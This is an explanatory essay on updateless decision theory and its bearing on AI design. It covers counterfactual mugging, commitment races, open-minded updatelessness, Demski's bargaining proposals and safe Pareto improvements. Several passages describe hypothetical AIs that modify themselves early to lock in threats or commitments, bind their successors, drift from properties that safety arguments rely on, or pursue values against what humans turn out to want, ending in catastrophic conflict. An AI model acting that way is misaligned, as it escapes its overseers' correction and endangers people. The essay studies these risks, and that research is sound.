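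Resolute choice is still narrower than updatelessness, because it only requires an agent to stand by a plan it actually made. If you first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, you have no plan to stand by, but you should still pay according to UDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory. To conclude that you should pay because a free commitment would have been worth having, you need the further principle that your choices should be best by some prior even after you have updated away from it. DiGiovanni considers this as a possible bedrock principle and says he can't call someone who accepts it wrong. But he sees no motivation for it, since the world in which the coin landed heads doesn't exist. He also cites Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality" as a precedent for judging a choice from the agent's perspective at the time of choosing.

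### Three separate questions

Kollin later said he had seen no good argument for paying in the counterfactual mugging. He also distinguishes three questions: whether updatelessness is rational, whether people should build updateless AI, and whether AIs will make themselves updateless. Someone could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the other two.

Even Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, isn't sure it is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he puts indexical values at the top of a list of open problems. An indexical value is one that refers to the agent's own position, such as wanting money for *me*, the person who saw tails. UDT scores outcomes from outside any such position, so it assumes that the agent has no indexical values, though humans seem to have them. Dai also doubts whether UDT is right to treat different rules for anthropic updating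 as different preferences, and he asks where those preferences would come from.

Another item on his list is a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier and one CDT agent in ten, the UDT agents cooperate and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the CDT agents average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. This is awkward for anyone who recommends UDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer. The example bears more on the algorithm idea than on updatelessness, since Dai says the same of TDT agents, which do update.

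The debate about rationality has recently turned to method. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, from March 2026, DiGiovanni objects to using a verdict about what to do in some case to justify a claim about how to decide. Christiano's confidence that the right odds are 99% looks like such a verdict, as does many people's feeling about the mugging that nobody should hand over $100 for nothing. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a philosopher's attack on FDT, says that nearly all philosophers sympathetic to the rationalist community complain about the community's errors, especially in decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more conciliatory. It says that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", which makes comparing them odd.

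Reframing can remove much of the dispute, because nearly everyone agrees that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance early enough. But an agent created after the coin has landed tails never had that chance, and the two sides still disagree about whether it should pay.

Anyone designing an AI chooses its policy before the coins land. If the designer expects muggings and wants the AI to make money, it is better to build one that pays, regardless of what a philosopher would advise it to do after tails. But the designer then has to decide how much knowledge to build into the AI's prior. Demski shows how hard this is with a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime, instead of on a coin. The agent has to be ignorant enough of arithmetic to regard the answer as open, yet know enough to understand the game. The designer would have to decide, for example, how many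 shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use before it picks a policy. Demski sees no clear line between too updateless and not updateless enough.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to make this precise. The agent searches through short proofs, the predictor searches through medium-length ones that are enough to simulate the agent, and settling the coin takes a long proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't prove that no medium-length proof settles the coin, and if one did, every agent would trivially pass the predictor's test, whether it pays or refuses. Demski suggested that an agent could guess from experience that the number is hard to test. The commenter then proposed giving the agent a small, fixed amount of time to choose a successor program. Demski replied that with too little time, the agent's early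 beliefs could be so bad that it chooses a terrible policy.

He suspects that people really want all-upside updatelessness, with something weaker for mixed-upside cases. Demski and colleagues have since worked on the related problem of when an agent will keep its own properties over time, which matters because a safety argument about an AI is of little use if the AI will change the properties the argument relies on.

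Another commenter thought that studying updating decision theories is a waste of time because an AI won't keep one for long. The commenter reasoned that if an AI can turn itself today into an agent that will pay in a counterfactual mugging tomorrow, it should do so on ordinary expected utility grounds. That argument works only for muggings that are still in the future.

Dai and DiGiovanni argued about this in the comments under DiGiovanni's post. Dai expected that most agents in the universe will descend from ones that stopped updating, and found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody does it. DiGiovanni disagreed because those agents were bound by their predecessors, while he has no predecessor who bound him. He would have an agent become updateless with respect to the prior it holds when it makes the change, so that it keeps whatever it has learned by then.

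Dai questioned the choice of prior. A person unsure about updatelessness could resolve today to go back to today's prior if they are ever convinced. When that day comes, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen had they known about the idea, and go back to the prior they had then. DiGiovanni replied that this corrects a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical earlier self, a point of view he doesn't share. Another commenter worried about giving an earlier self so much authority, and asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have been able to lock in your choices for good.

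## Commitments made before all the possibilities are known

An agent that defers to an earlier self is limited by what that self could think of. The counterfactual mugging doesn't show this limit, because the agent knows all the rules from the start and lacks only the result of the coin toss. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a July 2023 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. They call such a discovery awareness growth. For example, a player might learn of a crucial rule halfway through a board game.

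Like Kollin's 2022 post, this post keeps updatelessness separate from UDT, so its formula for a policy's value doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Under EDT they would be conditional on the policy, as in UEDT, and under FDT they would come from something like Pearl's "do" applied to the algorithm's output.

### Why agents might commit too early

The three authors want to prevent advanced AI systems from making catastrophic commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) gives a reason why even a capable AI might commit before it has thought of everything relevant. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

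Kokotajlo considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how they came to face them. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. It therefore gains by committing before it learns of the other side's commitments. What matters is how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, not the time at which it commits. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents racing to commit first have a reason to become updateless early.

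In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, because they use different formulas for a fair division. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo answers the objection that no intelligent system would be so stupid by saying that the AIs would make these commitments when they were still young and knew less. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but he recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

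### Alice and the crazy predictor

*Open-Minded Updatelessness* works through a version of Chicken in which a driver, Alice, faces a perfect predictor. The predictor moves first, knowing how Alice would respond to each move. Alice sees its move before making her own. If the predictor swerves and she dares, she gets 0, her best result. If it dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

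Alice will dare if the predictor swerves, so the outcome depends on how she would respond to a dare. If she would swerve, the predictor foresees this and dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare, the predictor swerves, and she gets 0. An updateful Alice always swerves once she sees a dare, since −1 is better than −10, so the predictor dares.

Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is. If her prior probability of meeting one is *p*, her two policies are worth:

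- always dare: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*
- swerve if the predictor dares: (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−1) = −1

She should therefore swerve if *p* is above 1/10. At *p* = 0.05, always daring is the better policy, with an expected value of −0.5. A normal predictor never dares against this policy, so if Alice sees a dare, she can be sure she is about to crash. An updateless Alice dares anyway, just as she would pay after tails in the counterfactual mugging.

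The "crazy" type might be a rational agent that has committed to a principle of fairness Alice has never heard of.

Suppose, then, that the crazy type has never occurred to her. Always daring seems to guarantee her 0. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible, and she realises that it may be crazy. (The example ignores the possibility that she misperceived the move.) She needs a new prior, because ordinary Bayesian updating can't produce her new beliefs. She had put all her probability on the normal predictor, and updating only moves probability among possibilities an agent already has in mind.

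An agent is closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. The plan may no longer make sense, for instance if the agent has learned of a rule that forbids the planned move.

An agent with ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness works out what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. It still doesn't update on its observations in the usual way. If Alice decides that her prior for the crazy type should have been 0.05, she dares and crashes, as a closed-minded agent would.

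Suppose she settles on 0.2 instead:

| Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average by the new prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice swerves, because −1 is better than −2. But a normal predictor can foresee this too, so it dares in order to make her think of the crazy type, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. The post calls an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policy the agent then prefers earns less against that adversary than its old policy would have.

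Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness is meant to prevent this. The agent revises its policy as before, unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy that it found acceptable before the discovery. Under this rule, Alice always dares in this game. No normal predictor can exploit her, but by her new prior she expects −2 when she could have expected −1. Because she can't tell which type of predictor has dared, she can deter the normal type only if she is also willing to crash into the crazy one.

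Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the ex-ante optimal version and accept that others can sometimes exploit it. They think the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In the discussion under the post, one of them added that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would still have chosen to swerve and normal predictors would have exploited her in the same way, so her late discovery leaves her no worse off.

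Kokotajlo was not convinced that this solves commitment races. If agents revise their priors whenever they learn of a strange new strategy, each has a reason to adopt strange strategies to make the others revise their priors and give in. The author replied that open-mindedness at least lets an agent keep thinking. An agent that always defers to its fully aware self needn't fear that a new idea will weaken its position, since it would have wanted to take that idea into account from the start.

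That reply is convincing only if the new prior is sensible. If Alice's prior for the crazy type reflects how common such agents are, one predictor's behaviour shouldn't change it much. But Kokotajlo is right if the prior changes sharply whenever somebody does something unexpected.

Another commenter thought that Alice only needed better probabilities, and that a commitment loses its value if she can revoke it. She could reserve some probability for "all the hypotheses I have thought of are wrong". The author agreed that she should, and that this might stop her from committing rashly. But reserving that probability doesn't determine what she should do once she learns what the missing hypothesis was.

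### Choosing the new prior

The result in the example depends on whether *p* is above or below 1/10, which the definition of open-mindedness doesn't determine. If Alice used the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal probability, she would assign one half to the crazy type. The post offers this as an unrealistic illustration. An agent that followed this rule would be easy to coerce, because it would give a large share of its prior to any threatening type it newly thought of. More realistically, Alice would ask what evolutionary or other processes produce the agents she might meet, and how often they produce one that prefers crashing to swerving.

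Philosophers who study awareness growth have a more modest proposal, called reverse Bayesianism. When you think of a new possibility, you keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If you thought A was twice as likely as B, you still do, however much probability you shift from them to the new possibility.

Critics, including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because becoming aware of a new possibility can give you reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose money is missing from a locked shop, and you think the cashier is four times as likely as the owner's son to have taken it, because only the cashier had a key. Then it occurs to you for the first time that someone could have copied the key. You should now suspect the son more relative to the cashier, but reverse Bayesianism requires you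 to keep the ratio at four to one.

The rule doesn't help Alice even where it holds. She began with only one type of predictor in mind, so she has no ratio to preserve. The rule also doesn't limit how much probability she should give the crazy type, so she could set *p* at 0.01 or 0.9.

A complete answer would be a procedure that gives a prior for any set of possibilities an agent might be aware of, perhaps by favouring simple or natural hypotheses. Kollin concedes that this would often take too much computation. He also allows that agents might discover better principles for setting priors, though it isn't clear that any correct ones exist. A commenter worried that so much depends on these questions that researchers should deal with them first.

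An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists three possible reasons: a fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may fear that later discoveries will give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or other agents may treat it better if it is closed-minded. The third is why agents race to commit. A fixed policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

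### Whether updateless agents would coordinate

In February 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on related problems, argued against the hope that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict because they will be updateless. He described a trade-off between learning and strategic strength. In Chicken, the cautious strategy is to see what the other player does and be aggressive only if they aren't. But a player who knows you will do this can be aggressive and win, so you would do better to commit before looking. Thinking hard about what the other player will do creates the same problem, so you may want to commit before doing much of that too.

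With Alice's payoffs, an agent that thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other side has committed expects −0.5 from committing to dare, compared with −1 from giving way. If two agents both reason like this, they both commit to daring and each get −10.

Soto argues that an agent wouldn't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. That decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned, which gives the other player the same leverage over it. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent learned, the agent is simply being updateless. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or would find it easy to reach outcomes that capture all mutual gains.

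Yudkowsky replied that this picture of agents afraid to learn didn't match updatelessness as he understood it. He argued that an updateless agent responds to information as its past self would have wanted, so learning something can't hurt it unless some perverse agent punishes it for knowing, even though the punisher also loses by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted that he had exaggerated their fear of information for illustration. But they have to decide in advance whether to let their actions depend on a piece of information. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and may clash as a result. He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Getting smarter makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but he thought bargaining was more like trying to beat a copy of yourself, which gets no easier.

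Yudkowsky is right about a single agent judged by its own prior. If Alice always follows the policy that is best according to her prior, then, judged by that prior, learning something never makes her worse off. But this guarantee depends on how good her prior is, and hers left out the crazy predictor. It also doesn't imply that two agents with different priors will avoid a crash.

One commenter suggested that an agent facing a bully should dare just often enough to make the bully regret it. This could work well in Alice's game. Suppose normal predictors have the same payoffs as she does, and can foresee how likely she is to dare but not what she will do. If she responds to a dare by daring 11% of the time, a normal predictor expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so it swerves. Against a crazy predictor she gets −1.99 on average. At *p* = 0.2 her policy is worth about −0.4, which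 is better than either policy in the table, and normal predictors no longer exploit her. The benefit disappears if the predictor can foresee her actual choice. Soto worried that the other player might respond with a further commitment, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from theirs.

Others propose that agents be updateless about what they observe but not about what they work out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have a motive to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between observation and reasoning, and saw no guarantee that other agents would not exploit those who followed this policy.

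### Updatelessness and learning

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) comes to open-mindedness through a different problem, beginning with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that same toss. If it had landed heads, you would have received $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid after tails. If paying once is right by the prior, so is paying every week forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who were happy to pay at first would feel foolish.

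His deeper objection is that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense. He imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone who would behave updatefully on Earth. Suppose your prior gives this world a 1% chance and the reward is $1,000,000. Refusing to pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging is then worth $10,000 by your prior, while paying is worth about $4,900. You would refuse, even after a lifetime of evidence that you live on Earth. The claim that UDT pays in the mugging therefore depends on the agent's prior containing nothing like this.

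Demski considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. The agent acts on its prior updated on everything it had learned up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. If the delay is a year, the agent would pay when asked about a coin tossed last week, but would stop paying for the endless mugging after a year. It would also stop caring about the lizards. Demski uses the requirement mainly to show how badly UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

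Demski then answers an imaginary critic, who objects that UDT gives up money in the actual world only when it has a good reason, and that an agent that updates will want to modify itself to stop updating. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. Nobody has proved that UDT agents wouldn't modify themselves, and one with a broad, ignorant prior probably would.

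Demski's best argument imagines that we know exactly what humans value and can build a UDT agent to pursue it, but can't decide which of two priors is the human one. The AI will be able to find out which is right, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic. Even the critic wants the AI to update on this question. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we ought to have.

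This is a broader open-mindedness than Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed. One of them pointed out in reply to Demski that their agent revises its prior only when it conceives of a new possibility or changes its principles for setting priors. On their account, Alice would never stop paying in the endless mugging, because she knew from the start that the coin could land tails.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

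Demski also suggests treating the possible worlds in an agent's prior as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and the predictor will ask for $100 five times, all based on the same coin flip. You would maximize the product of your wealth after heads and your wealth after tails, rather than their average. If you pay twice, you end up with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives $30,500 and $200, for a product of 6,100,000. So you pay twice and then stop, which limits how much you lose in the tails world.

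Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops this into a proposal for AIs that have to learn what humans want. Suppose an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and can soon find out which. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If the values under each hypothesis apply only to the world in which it is true, UDT has the AI find out and act accordingly, for an expected value of 95. But if they apply equally to both worlds, making rainbows in both is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while acting on what the AI learns is still worth 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

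Demski proposes that the hypotheses bargain, with the updateful policy as the fallback if they reach no agreement. Under the puppy hypothesis, the fallback scores 90 and making rainbows everywhere scores 0, so bargaining rules out making rainbows everywhere. The method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposed preferences, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. A commenter objected that if humans really care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is the right answer. Demski thinks this depends on whether the even odds describe what humans want or their uncertainty about what they want.

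LessWrong's reference page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists only three posts, the 2023 post and these two by Demski. The Center on Long-Term Risk has continued to work on hasty commitments with a different approach. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but the other might then exploit the promise by demanding more, much as the normal predictor exploits Alice.

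A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The two AIs might keep their demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They wouldn't have to agree on what is fair, which is where the AIs in Kokotajlo's example failed. But an AI that commits too early could rule out such an agreement, for itself or its successors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests of whether current models are willing to make commitments of that kind.
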